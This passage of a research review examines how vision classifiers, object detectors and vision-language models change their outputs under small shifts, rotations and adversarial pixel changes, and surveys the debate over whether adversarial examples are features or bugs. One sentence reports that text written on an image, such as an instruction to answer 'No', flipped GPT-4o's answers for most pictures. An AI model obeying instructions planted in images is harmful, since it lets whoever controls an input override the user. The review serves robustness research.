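Most of the loss that Shankar and colleagues measured remains after human reviewers remove dissimilar frames. For a ResNet-152, the review reduced the loss from 16.2 to 14.4 points on the ImageNet clips and from 10.0 to 8.9 on the YouTube clips. Gu and colleagues did not have people review their frames in this way.

Networks trained on noisy, blurred or compressed pictures did no better than others, with typical losses of 15.6 and 16.6 points. This is evidence against video compression as the cause, although compression damages some frames more than others and a worst-case score would pick those out. Further training on video frames raised ResNet-50's accuracy on the ImageNet clips by 13 points but did not change the loss. On the YouTube clips, the same training raised accuracy by 34 points and cut the loss from 13.2 to 9.4 points.

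These results don't show that movement caused the errors. Two frames a third of a second apart can differ in lighting, focus, pose and the position of everything in view, and the reviewers rejected only large differences. Frames further from the starting frame caused errors more often, but we would expect that from any gradual change, including movement. The video tests are therefore good evidence that classifiers make errors after ordinary changes that people hardly notice, but only indirect evidence about aliasing.

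The two 2019 studies also seem to disagree about whether better networks are steadier. Gu and colleagues found that more accurate models were more robust, while Shankar and colleagues found that accuracy on the worst frames rose in step with ordinary accuracy, so the gap remained. Both can be true, because a similar loss in points is a smaller share of a higher starting accuracy. On the ImageNet clips, AlexNet lost 17 points (from 49.4 to 32.0 per cent) and the best ResNet-152 lost 15 (from 84.8 to 70.2), so AlexNet kept 65 per cent of its original accuracy and the ResNet kept 83 per cent. Gu and colleagues counted only clips whose starting frame the network had labelled correctly, and a measure of that kind favours the better network. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) objects that Gu and colleagues' score partly reflects ordinary accuracy.

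The same work also casts doubt on using robustness to artificial colour changes to predict robustness on video, a link that Gu and colleagues had found. A network trained on images with altered colour saturation lost only 1 point when the saturation changed, against 12 for an ordinary network, but it still lost 18 points on video, almost as many as the ordinary network's 19.

Gu and colleagues add that 99.9 per cent of the brittleness in their videos falls outside the usual definition of an adversarial example. That is unsurprising if the definition allows only small pixel-wise changes, because even slight movements exceed that limit. All these networks date from 2019 or earlier, so the rates can't be assumed to hold for newer encoders such as DINOv2.

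### Strange poses, and detectors that must follow the object

Turning a solid object brings some surfaces into view and hides others, which no shift or rotation of the photograph can reproduce. *Strike (with) a Pose* (2018) used computer-rendered objects to search for orientations that a classifier gets wrong. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes this search as an attack by someone who knows the network's weights and can turn the object however they like. Because the turn can be large, an error on an upside-down school bus may mean only that the network's training images rarely showed one from that angle. That would be a failure to generalise to new views rather than the instability seen with one-pixel shifts. Photographer's bias might contribute to both problems.

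Object detectors have to meet a stricter requirement than classifiers because they draw a box around each object as well as labeling it. When an object moves within the image, its label must stay the same (invariance) and its box must move with it (equivariance).

Shankar and colleagues ran three detectors on the ImageNet clips and scored them by mean average precision, which rewards finding objects and penalises false detections. Scores fell from between 63 and 79 on the starting frames to between 49 and 64 on the worst neighbouring frames, a loss of 12 to 16 points. When they ignored the labels and scored only the boxes, the loss was still 11 to 12 points, so the detectors were worse at locating objects as well as naming them.

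*Shift Equivariance in Object Detection* (2020) proposes measuring the gap between the best and worst average precision that a detector can get when each picture is shifted slightly. Average precision ranks the detections from all pictures together by confidence, so the worst shift for one picture depends on the shifts chosen for the others. With shifts of at most one pixel, finding the exact gap on the validation pictures of COCO, a standard detection dataset, would need $2^{10000}$ calculations. The paper's method instead goes through the pictures one at a time, picking the best (or worst) shift for each while keeping the others fixed. This may miss the true extremes, so the result is a lower limit on the true gap.

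Three years later, *Evaluating Machine Learning Models with NERO* (2023) criticized researchers for still judging detectors by scores averaged over a dataset, although work on small shifts had shown detectors to be very vulnerable to them. It proposed reporting performance at every position. An average would not reveal, for instance, that a detector misses a person only near the left edge. The architecture of Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector that Shankar and colleagues also tested, doesn't guarantee equivariance, and NERO trains versions of it on differently augmented data to vary how equivariant they are.

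### Questions about shifted pictures

A vision-language model usually passes the output of an image encoder, often a vision transformer, through a connecting layer to a language model. Aliasing in the encoder can therefore affect the answer, but the language model might reduce this effect.

Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, tested seven models that answer questions about images. Most of their results come from NaturalBench, a set of 7,600 items that pairs each question with two photographs that call for different answers, so that a model can't succeed by ignoring the picture. They shifted each picture cyclically by 4, 8, 12 or 16 pixels to the left or right, and rotated it by 30 degrees each way on a canvas large enough to keep the corners. They then measured the percentage of altered copies that changed the model's answer (the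 complement of consistency) and the percentage of pictures with at least one changed answer (the complement of worst-case robustness).

| Model | Single shifts that changed the answer | Pictures changed by some shift | Single rotations that changed the answer | Pictures changed by some rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6 | 17 | 8 | 17 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 8 | 24 | 14 | 30 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 4 | 11 | 7 | 14 |
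| Phi-3.5-Vision | 5 | 14 | 16 | 27 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 5 | 14 | 12 | 21 |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 19 | 8 | 15 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7 | 17 | 8 | 16 |

The rates for single shifts look similar to those for image classifiers under crop shifts, though the shifts here are longer and the task is different. The failures are also concentrated in certain pictures, as they are for classifiers. If each of eight shifts independently changed Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answer 6 per cent of the time, at least one shift would change it for 39 per cent of pictures, but the measured figure is 17 per cent. For pictures where at least one shift changes the answer, about a third of the shifts do so (the first column divided by the second), which is close to the share for DINOv2's labels.

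The pictures in these tests can be up to 1,024 pixels wide, and some models shrink them further. LLaVA-1.5 works at 336 pixels, so a 4-pixel shift in the widest pictures moves its input by only 1.3 pixels. The seam left by a cyclic shift can't fully explain the changed answers, because padding or cropping the picture evenly on all sides also changed Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answer for 17 per cent of pictures.

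The figures for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash come from 560 pictures and are uncertain by about three percentage points either way, so they don't show a difference between the two models. A more serious problem is that Rosenfeld and colleagues report no control in which a closed model answered the same question about the same picture several times. They turned off random sampling wherever they could, but commercial services can still give varying replies to identical requests. If 1 per cent of replies to identical requests varied, eight queries would produce at least one change for about 8 per cent of pictures, nearly half the observed rate. Correcting for this would lower the rates for single shifts by only about one percentage point. The open models' results show that a rate of 17 per cent can arise without such noise, but not how much of it affected the closed models.

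The rates for rotation need separate caution because turning a picture can change the right answer, as with the benchmark question "Is the squirrel climbing up?" Rosenfeld and colleagues had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, sort the questions by whether their answers depend on orientation, and then rotated the pictures in 30-degree steps through the full circle. Answers changed more often for questions that depend on orientation, as they should, but a considerable number also changed for the other questions.

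At least one of the alterations changed GPT-4o's answer for 93 per cent of pictures, but red text written across the image, such as an instruction to answer "No", changed 92 per cent on its own. The 93 per cent figure therefore mostly reflects the model responding to words in a picture, which is a serious security problem but has little to do with movement.

How often a shift changes the answer also depends on the kind of question. On SeedBench, a benchmark with a wider range of questions, at least one shift changed Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answer for 31 per cent of pictures when the question was about the number of objects or the wording of a text, but for only 14 per cent when it was about the scene in general. Counting and reading depend on fine detail, which aliasing harms most. They are also harder, and hard questions produce near-ties between answers.

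### Stable answers are more often right

A model should be wrong more often when its top two answers are nearly tied. Rosenfeld and colleagues found evidence of this. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 78.7 per cent of NaturalBench's questions correctly, but 88 per cent of those on which its answer stayed the same across all 27 alterations of the picture. They report that 71 per cent of questions were stable in this way, but other figures in their paper imply 64 per cent. These two shares imply an accuracy of only about 56 to 62 per cent on the remaining questions, compared with 50 per cent for guessing between two possible answers.

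So on many of the questions where a small shift can change the answer, the model was already unsure. That fits a correlation of 0.76 between stability and the model's confidence. But low confidence doesn't explain every case. When asked whether a picture shows two monarch butterflies, Qwen2.5-VL-7B switched from "yes" to "no" after the picture moved by two pixels, and the probabilities swung widely instead of staying near one half. A single example can't show how common such swings are.

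Rewording the question is a second test of the same kind. Answers that stayed the same across both the altered pictures and ten rewordings were correct 89 per cent of the time. Those that also stayed the same when the question was translated into other languages were correct 91 per cent of the time, though only 43 per cent of questions passed all three tests. Answers that are stable when the picture changes also tend to be stable when the wording changes, and roughly three quarters of this statistical link is explained by both kinds of stability depending on the model's confidence.

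Stability in one model helps to predict errors in another. Rosenfeld and colleagues recorded which questions the small open models answered stably, and trained a simple linear classifier to predict from this whether Gemini 2.0 Flash would be right. Gemini answered 82 per cent of the questions correctly. At a setting where 92 per cent of the selected answers were correct, the classifier selected 40 per cent of all Gemini's correct answers, compared with 21 per cent when answers were selected by Gemini's own confidence. Some of the same questions must therefore be hard for different models, although the overlap is loose, with correlations of 0.11 to 0.35 between the models' patterns of stability.

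A user can therefore check a few shifted copies of a picture with little effort and treat a changed answer as a warning. However, about one in eight of the stable answers was wrong, and checking more shifted copies would not have exposed those errors.

### Answers lost, answers gained

When Wani and colleagues count changes, they compute the probability of each option in a multiple-choice question and take the highest as the model's answer. This avoids the noise that comes from letting the model write its answer freely. Their main results are for Qwen3-VL-2B on SeedBench, averaged over four samples of 3,500 pictures. They use the same cyclic shifts and 30-degree rotations as Rosenfeld and colleagues.

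A single shift changed the model's answer 6.2 per cent of the time, and a single rotation 12.2 per cent. At least one shift changed the answer for 17 per cent of pictures, the same share as for Qwen2.5-VL-7B in the other study. The model was right about 61.7 per cent of the unaltered pictures. In one sample of 27,944 shifted copies, 694 right answers became wrong and 618 wrong answers became right, so average accuracy fell by only a quarter of a percentage point. Among 6,986 rotated copies, 390 right answers became wrong and 262 wrong answers became right, which lowered accuracy by nearly two points.

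Shifts changed 4 per cent of the right answers to wrong ones and corrected 6 per cent of the wrong ones. The remaining changes, about a quarter of the total, were from one wrong option to another. Wrong answers were therefore less stable than right ones, which is consistent with the link between stability and correctness.

Some alterations that don't move the image have similar effects. In a small check on 100 pictures from another dataset, slight blurring changed the same model's answer 8.0 per cent of the time and JPEG compression 7.4 per cent, while changes in brightness and contrast had almost no effect. The sample is too small to show whether blur or shifts matter more, but the results suggest that these models react to disturbed fine detail in general, which small shifts can also cause.

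### How far does the representation move?

Wani and colleagues also measure internal changes that may leave the answer intact. They take the representation $e(x)$ in the last layer of the language model and compare the picture $x$ with its altered copy $x'$. They scale the result by the typical distance between unrelated pictures $x_i$ and $x_j$:

$$\text{drift} = \frac{1 - \cos\big(e(x),\,e(x')\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{i \ne j}\big[1 - \cos\big(e(x_i),\,e(x_j)\big)\big]}.$$

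The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, whatever their magnitudes. A drift of zero means the direction has not changed, and 100 per cent means the altered picture is as far from the original as a randomly chosen other picture is.

The average drift was 4.1 per cent for shifts, 8.8 per cent for rotations and 77.7 per cent for text written on the image. The figure for text supports the paper's warning about hidden instability, but those for shifts and rotations hardly do, because they are small. The standard deviation for shifts was 14.8 points, so a minority of pictures probably drifted much further than the average. In their own comparison, Rosenfeld and colleagues found that alterations that changed the network's answer moved its internal values further at every layer than alterations that didn't.

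Wani and colleagues measured these particular drifts while the model wrote its answer in its own words, so a change of wording counts as drift even if the meaning is the same. They acknowledge this and base their conclusions on readings taken before the model begins to answer. In those readings, the cosine similarity between the original and the copy was 0.989 for shifts, 0.963 for rotations and 0.866 for text, the same order as the drifts.

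### Are larger models steadier?

Wani and colleagues say larger models are not more stable, and their clearest example is Gemma 3. On SeedBench, the version with 12 billion weights was more accurate than the version with 4 billion (53 against 47 per cent), but its answers changed more often after single shifts (14.5 against 9.7 per cent of the time) and rotations (25.9 against 17.3 per cent). The differences were smaller on MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions, at 8.8 against 7.9 per cent for shifts and 15.9 against 12.9 per cent for rotations.

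The Qwen3-VL family shows no clear trend with model size. Counting all alterations, including text on the image, at least one affected 38 per cent of pictures for the smallest model, 48 per cent for the next and 40 per cent for the one after that. A fourth, much larger model scored worst, but it also answered fewer questions correctly under this method of scoring, and Wani and colleagues set it aside. But Rosenfeld and colleagues found that the larger model's answers changed less often in the older Qwen2.5-VL family, where some shift changed the answer for 24 per cent of pictures with the smaller model and 17 per cent with the larger.

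Weak models can also look steadier than they are, because a model that always gives the same answer is never changed by a shift in the image. The smallest model that Wani and colleagues tested, LLaVA-OneVision with half a billion weights, was the steadiest, but it answered only 33 per cent of SeedBench's questions correctly, where guessing among four options would give 25 per cent. Larger models may seem less stable partly because they make more use of the image. The evidence suggests that size alone doesn't reliably bring stability, but it doesn't establish that larger models are worse.

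### Recognising a rotation

All the tests so far measure whether a model's answer stays the same when the image changes. Other tests require the model to answer questions about the rotation itself, and failing them doesn't necessarily mean the model is unstable.

*Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* showed six models two pictures and asked whether the second was a rotated copy of the first. The second was either the first picture turned by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, or a turned copy of a different picture. On photographs, GPT-5.2 was right 99.5 per cent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 92.7 per cent. Among the open models, Qwen2.5-VL-32B reached 77.7 per cent and Qwen3-VL-8B 50.3, which is no better than chance. When the pictures were handwritten characters from 50 scripts, many of them rare, and the rotations ranged from 10 to 90 degrees, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell to 75.6 per cent and Gemini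 2.5 Pro's to 76.9.

The same models named the object in rotated pictures correctly 94.5 to 100 per cent of the time, and the paper concludes that they rely on recognising the object as a shortcut around geometry. The naming results support this less than they seem to, because the models saw the same pairs of pictures, each including an unturned original, and had to choose among seven categories. A model could have named a dog from the upright photograph without recognising the turned one.

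The scores near 50 per cent also need careful interpretation, because they come from models that almost always answered "no". Qwen3-VL-8B accepted only 0.5 per cent of the truly rotated photographs and wrongly accepted none of the others. It may be unable to recognise rotation, or it may have applied a strict reading of the question. With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-5.2 recognised 85 per cent of the rotated pairs of Malayalam characters instead of 34, and its accuracy on the other pairs fell only from 94 to 91 per cent. It evidently had an ability that the first prompt failed to bring out. For Qwen3-VL-30B, adding a sheet of characters shown at four angles raised recognition on the same script from 2 to 87 per cent, but the model also accepted three quarters of the pairs that didn't match, so it seems to have switched from answering "no" to answering "yes" rather than become better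 at recognising rotation.

### Predicting what a rotation would reveal

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Yet Unpredictable*, go a step further and don't show the rotated picture at all. Their model sees a short string of characters and has to say what it would read if the image were turned upside down. They use only characters that turn into other readable characters. If $\rho$ gives each character's upside-down form, the right answer for a string $c_1 c_2 \dots c_n$ is

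$$\rho(c_n)\,\rho(c_{n-1})\cdots\rho(c_1).$$

By this rule, 168 becomes 891 because the digits reverse order, the 6 becomes a 9, and the 1 and 8 don't change.

Six of the nine open models read more than 93 per cent of the 342 strings correctly in both the original and the turned image, but none of the nine correctly predicted how a string would read when turned more than 6.1 per cent of the time. Qwen2.5-VL-3B read 99.4 per cent in both conditions and predicted 0.3 per cent, or one string. Prompts that spelled out the steps or the rule made little difference. On a second set of 68 drawings and signs that look like something else upside down, the models predicted the turned meaning in 9 to 26 per cent of cases. Wang and colleagues did not test closed models.

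An upside-down 168 looks like an ordinary 891, so high scores for reading the turned image don't show that a model is stable under rotation. Stability wouldn't help with the prediction either, because a model that gave the same output after rotation would have to read 168 and 891 as the same string. The prediction requires equivariance, which means that the output changes in a way that matches the rotation.

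The string-rotation test may not even measure vision. When Wang and colleagues typed the strings into the prompt and left out the images, the models still failed to predict the rotated form, especially for strings of several characters. Aliasing can't have caused those failures, because there were no pixels to sample.

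## Are unstable predictions mere faults, or do they follow real patterns in the data?

Some pixel-wise attacks alter faint but real patterns that predict the label, and others exploit faults that arise by accident in a single network's training. Instability under one-pixel shifts looks more like a fault, mainly because networks redesigned to withstand such shifts lose little accuracy. But the main works in this dispute cover only pixel-wise changes, so any conclusion about shifts is partly inference.

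### Patterns that predict the label but are easy to reverse

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue that networks are vulnerable because they use patterns that are both informative and fragile. Training lowers the loss using whatever patterns the data offer, and the usual loss does not favour patterns that people can see.

Their definitions assume two classes, with labels $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. A feature is any function $f$ that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. It is useful if it correlates with the label:

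$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\, f(x)\big] \ge \rho > 0.$$

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives an attacker who may add any change $\delta$ from an allowed set $\Delta(x)$:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second.

An invented example shows how a feature can follow a real pattern in the data and still make predictions unstable. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers. Suppose each number is on average 0.05 standard deviations higher in one class and 0.05 lower in the other, with independent noise. A single number then predicts the class correctly only 52 per cent of the time. The sum of all 3,072 is right 99.7 per cent of the time, because its average in each class lies $0.05\sqrt{3072} \approx 2.8$ standard deviations from the midpoint between the classes. If an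 attacker moves every number by 0.1 standard deviations towards the other class, the pattern reverses and the sum's accuracy drops to 0.3 per cent.

### Training on labels that look wrong

To show that real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which nearly every label looks wrong. They took a picture of, say, a dog and chose another class, such as cat. Then they searched for a small change to its pixels that made an ordinary network classify it as a cat, and they labeled the altered picture "cat", though a person would still see a dog. They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on normal photographs with correct labels.

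With randomly chosen new classes, the new network labelled 63.3 per cent of CIFAR-10's test pictures correctly. Guessing would give 10 per cent, and training on the original data gave 95.3 per cent. On a reduced version of ImageNet, training on the altered data gave 87.9 per cent, compared with 96.6 per cent for the original data.

Random relabelling has a weakness because the attack may also slightly strengthen robust patterns, which the new network could then learn from. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that such leakage could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of an 88 per cent accuracy.

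Ilyas and colleagues dealt with this problem in another version of the experiment, where they assigned the new classes by a fixed rule so that, for example, every altered dog became a "cat". A network that relied on the visible features of dogs would then call normal dogs cats. The new network nevertheless correctly labelled 43.7 per cent of the normal pictures in CIFAR-10 and 64.4 per cent in the reduced ImageNet. It must have learned much of this from the faint changes, and what it learned also applied to unaltered photographs.

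In the reverse experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training pictures to keep only the features used by a network trained to resist attacks. A new network given ordinary training on these pictures resisted attacks fairly well, so the choice of training data alone can make a network more or less vulnerable.

The account also explains why an attack designed for one network often fools another. If both networks learned the same fragile patterns, an attack that reverses those patterns affects both. In a test of five architectures, those that learned most from the relabelled pictures were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples.

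### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that an attacker can also fool a network without using any such pattern. He trained a target network $f$ and ten others, $f_1, \dots, f_{10}$, on the same data. For a picture with correct label $y$ and a chosen wrong label $t$, his program searches for an altered copy $x'$ that minimises

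$$L(f, x', t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x', y).$$

The first term pushes the target network towards the wrong label, and the second keeps the other ten on the correct one. A change that reversed a pattern common to all the networks would raise the second term, so the search favours changes that affect only the target.

Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment on CIFAR-10, changing every label to the next class in the list. The table gives his results, in per cent, for changes limited in the $\ell_2$ norm. The last two columns are for a network trained on the altered pictures and tested on normal ones.

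| Attack | Fools the target network | Fools a newly trained network | Gives the correct label | Gives the next label in the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.9 | 82.5 | 33.2 | 27.3 |
| Nakkiran's | 99.3 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 70.8 |

With the standard attack, the new network gave the correct label more often than the wrong label that had been paired with the visible content in training. With Nakkiran's attack, it learned to give the visible content those wrong labels. His adversarial examples fooled the target network as reliably as the standard ones but contained almost nothing that helped classify other pictures.

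He also built a task with no fragile pattern in the data. The pictures are either all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and a tenth of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier could separate the two kinds even if an attacker changed every pixel by up to 0.9, on a scale where black is $-1$ and white is 1. He trained a ResNet-18 until it fitted 99.9 per cent of its 10,000 examples. It then changed its answer for almost every test picture when the attacker changed the pixels by only 0.01. The network had been robust after a single pass through the data, and became fragile by fitting the wrong labels.

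Nakkiran also objects that, as non-robust features are defined, every dataset has them, so we learn nothing about the data by finding them. For any robust feature $f$, we can define $f'$ to equal $f$ on every picture that can occur in the data but to have the opposite sign on pictures that can't. Then $f'$ is exactly as useful as $f$, but an attacker can reverse its sign by moving a picture slightly off the data.

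Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, accept most of this. They say they claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, and that removing bugs therefore won't remove the problem. They also count it as support that Nakkiran's examples don't fool other networks, since their account links fooling other networks to teaching new ones. They grant that the definition still needs a more precise theory, and rely on the experiments, whose results a feature like $f'$ couldn't have produced.

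That answer is fair, but it means the relabelling experiment shows only that one widely used method of attacking networks works partly through real patterns in the data. It doesn't show that any particular wrong prediction comes from such a pattern, and predictions that change under a shift would have to be tested separately.

### Artefacts, which are neither signal nor noise

The two possibilities considered so far are that a fragile feature is a real pattern or an accident of training. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, adds a third, the artefact, which arises when a method of observing or processing interacts with what it is applied to. An artefact can help with prediction, as a signal does, without being a property of the thing observed.

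His standard example is lens flare. The bright rings in a photograph reliably indicate where a light source is and how strong it is, but their shape depends on the lens as much as on the light. Another example, from signal processing, is the Gibbs phenomenon, in which a sum of smooth waves overshoots beside a sudden jump in the signal. The overshoot shows where the jump is but gives a false value for the signal there. People who know how these effects arise can allow for them, but someone who doesn't might mistake a flare for an object in the scene.

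Buckner starts from a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green before some future date or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits both generalisations equally well, yet we expect future emeralds to be green. Quine replied that evolution gave people a sense of similarity that picks out useful properties. Buckner thinks the relabelling results could mean that a network's measure of similarity picks out other properties that predict just as well. Some of these could be real but invisible to people, just as many birds, which have an extra type of colour receptor, can see contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to us. Others could be artefacts of the network. Since artefacts can also be predictive, success in prediction can't show which properties are real.

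To tell them apart, Buckner proposes that researchers work out which design choices produce which features, check whether a feature also turns up with very different methods, and find out whether changing the feature changes anything in the world. For example, he used to get a migraine aura when cycling through a particular sunlit forest. The aura predicted the forest perfectly, but taking medicine against it would not have changed the trees.

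Buckner himself raises the main difficulties. Whether something counts as an artefact can depend on its purpose, since a film director may add lens flares deliberately. Checking with different methods works only if researchers know which parts of the design to vary. And requiring that a feature have effects in the world may be too strict for some sciences.

His description of non-robust features as ones that people can't comprehend also doesn't match the formal definition, which depends only on which changes the attacker may make. A person can clearly see a thin outline even when a small shift disrupts a network's response to it.

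### Do people respond to the same patterns?

If the fragile patterns played no part in human vision, adversarial changes would affect people only as noise does. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested this prediction with 38 people in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They designed each change to fool ten convolutional networks at once, and they blurred the networks' input towards the edges to imitate the eye. The changes were visible, reaching 32 steps on the 255-step brightness scale in the main comparison. Each picture appeared for about 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by patterns that cut short further visual processing, and the viewer chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog".

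People made more mistakes on the adversarial pictures than on unaltered ones. They also made more mistakes than on a control in which the same change was flipped upside down, so poorer image quality alone didn't explain the errors. The difference from the control was clear for pets and vegetables but borderline for spiders and snakes. In another condition, viewers chose between two wrong labels, and the changes were slightly larger, at up to 40 steps. For example, an aeroplane might carry a change aimed at "dog", and the choices would be "dog" and "cat". Viewers chose the targeted label more often than chance.

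People were generally not fooled when they had unlimited time. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that feedback connections in the brain, which these networks lack, may protect people. But people may still be vulnerable to kinds of attack that such networks can't be used to design. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), from an overlapping team, reports that subtle changes influence people's judgements too.

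In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested whether people can predict which label a machine will give an image. In eight experiments with five sets of adversarial images, people picked the machine's label over relevant alternatives more often than chance, even for images that look like nonsense. Buckner says Zhou and Firestone take this to mean that networks judge what something looks like without separating that from what it is.

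*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* disputes the result, finding that the agreement was weak and varied widely between people and between images. People seemed to make educated guesses from superficial features such as colour, helped by the short list of labels. Agreement fell to nearly chance in five further experiments that controlled for the choice of images, labels and attack.

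Elsayed and colleagues removed pictures whose class was obvious from colour or brightness and compared each adversarial change with its own upside-down copy, so their result is harder to explain as people guessing from colour. It suggests that some adversarial changes contain information that human vision also uses, at least briefly. It is also evidence against the view that these attacks work only through accidents of one network, although the attacks were built to fool ten networks at once, and such attacks are the most likely to use patterns common to many networks.

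### A cat category that fills the space of images

A preprint from March 2026, by Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, looks at everything a network would accept as an example of a category. For a category $c$, they define the network's perceptual manifold as

$$\{x : p(c \mid x) > 0.9\},$$

the set of all inputs that the network assigns to $c$ with more than 90 per cent confidence. To sample it, their program starts from random pixels and changes them step by step until the confidence passes the threshold.

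They measure the size of the set by the number of directions in which the samples vary. If $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_D$ are the variances along the samples' principal axes, the participation ratio is

$$d = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

Three equal variances give 3. Variances of 1, 0.1 and 0.1 give about 1.4, because nearly all the variation lies along one axis.

The inputs that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network assigned to each category had a participation ratio, a measure of effective dimension, of about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. Photographs of the same category had about 10. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the ratio was over 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs. Since volume usually grows exponentially with dimension, Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks accept exponentially more inputs than people do, and most of the sampled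 inputs look like noise. A set that spreads in almost every direction also passes close to almost every picture, so a small change can move a picture into it. In their simplified model, with $D$ input dimensions and a set of dimension $d$, the missing dimensions contribute $(D-d)/6$ to the expected squared distance between a random picture and the set. For CIFAR-10 this is about 510 when $d$ is 10, and only 2 when $d$ is 3,060.

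They tested the idea on 18 networks that varied in resistance to pixel-wise attacks. The more resistant networks had sets with fewer dimensions, and the program had to move further from random pixels to reach them. Even the most resistant had a participation ratio of about 250. A few of their lowest-dimensional categories produced samples that people could recognise as a horse, a dog or a deer.

Salvatore and colleagues see this as a problem for the feature-based account, since resistant networks seem to shrink the whole set of pictures they accept, not just ignore certain patterns. Simple geometry supports their objection, because a network that ignores a pattern accepts pictures whatever that pattern's value, which makes the set larger.

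The comparison with people is indirect, though, because it uses photographs to represent the images that people accept, and people also recognise cats in drawings and grainy pictures. Adding faint noise to photographs would hardly change their participation ratio, because the noise has little variance, so the gap in that measure is probably real. Noise matters more for the paper's second measure, which estimates dimension from the distances between neighbouring samples. At a fine enough scale, noise can vary in every direction, and so can the pictures that people accept.

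Part of the result may also come from the sampling procedure. The samples start as random pixels, which already vary in nearly all 3,072 directions. If a network becomes confident after a small change, the samples stay close to their starting points and keep nearly all of that variation. A high participation ratio and a short distance would then reflect the same thing, so their correlation would not independently support the theory.

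For the CLIP encoder, Salvatore and colleagues required a similarity of 0.6 between image and caption, but ordinary photographs reach only about 0.3 with simple captions. The set they measured therefore leaves out typical photographs of the category. A caption of random letters gave a set with as many dimensions as "a photo of a bedroom" did, which suggests that the measurement depends little on the caption's meaning.

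### Does a one-pixel shift reverse a useful pattern?

The definitions of Ilyas and colleagues leave the allowed changes open, so $\Delta(x)$ could contain shifted copies instead of pixel-wise changes. But shifts have a symmetry that an attacker's changes lack. A photographer is about as likely to take a given view as the same view one pixel to the side. Photographer's bias doesn't alter this much, because the position of objects varies by far more than a pixel. If $\tau$ is a small shift, then for every feature $f$

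$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(\tau x)\big] \approx \mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big].$$

Now let $\bar f(x)$ be the average of $f$ over a few such shifts. It correlates with the label as strongly as $f$ does, and so

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,\big(f(x) - \bar f(x)\big)\big] \approx 0.$$

The part of a feature that changes when the picture shifts slightly is therefore almost uncorrelated with the label. This holds for any function of the picture, including a network's final score. This conclusion depends on the assumed symmetry and does not appear in any of the works discussed here. If the symmetry holds, a network gains nothing on average from its sensitivity to one-pixel shifts. The symmetry doesn't cover an attacker's pixel-wise changes, because pictures altered in that way occur in the data less often than the originals.

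The definition can still classify such a feature as useful and non-robust. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) describes features that combine a useful, robust part with a useless, fragile one. A feature disrupted by shifts would be of this kind, with $\bar f$ as the useful part. Engstrom and colleagues point out that such features couldn't have produced the relabelling result, because the attack would reverse only the useless part.

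If the shift-sensitive part helped with prediction, removing it should lower accuracy noticeably. The redesigned networks described earlier, alias-free and polyphase, usually lost little accuracy, and some gained. This is some evidence that the shift-sensitive part doesn't help, which fits the argument from symmetry, but it isn't proof because these designs change other things as well.

Real patterns in the data may still explain why networks use so much detail that aliasing can distort. Engstrom and colleagues discuss a finding that networks can learn to classify pictures from high-frequency detail alone. Training for accuracy can therefore lead a network to use such detail, which causes aliasing in layers with a stride. The instability would then come from how the network samples a real pattern. Real patterns also determine how far the top label's score exceeds the others, and therefore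 which pictures a small sampling error can cause the network to misclassify or relabel.

### Which account fits best?

Shift failures are bugs in a broad sense, but they differ from the bugs that Nakkiran built, which arise from fitting wrong labels or from quirks that differ between networks trained on the same data. Strides remove the guarantee of stability whatever the network's weights are, and however good the training labels. Researchers have largely not measured whether one network's shift failures also occur in another. The vision-language models that Rosenfeld and colleagues tested tended to be unstable on some of the same questions, but perhaps only because those questions are hard.

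A version of the relabelling experiment could test this directly. Researchers would collect pictures whose predicted label changes when the crop shifts by one pixel, give the shifted copies the new, wrong label, and train a fresh network on them. They would need a control with the same wrong labels on the unshifted pictures, because a network can learn something useful from another network's mistakes alone. In an example from Engstrom and colleagues, a model labels green pictures "frog", and a network trained on those labels learns a rough but useful rule. If the shift itself adds a predictive pattern, the fresh network should learn more from the shifted set than from the control. The argument from symmetry implies that there would be no difference.

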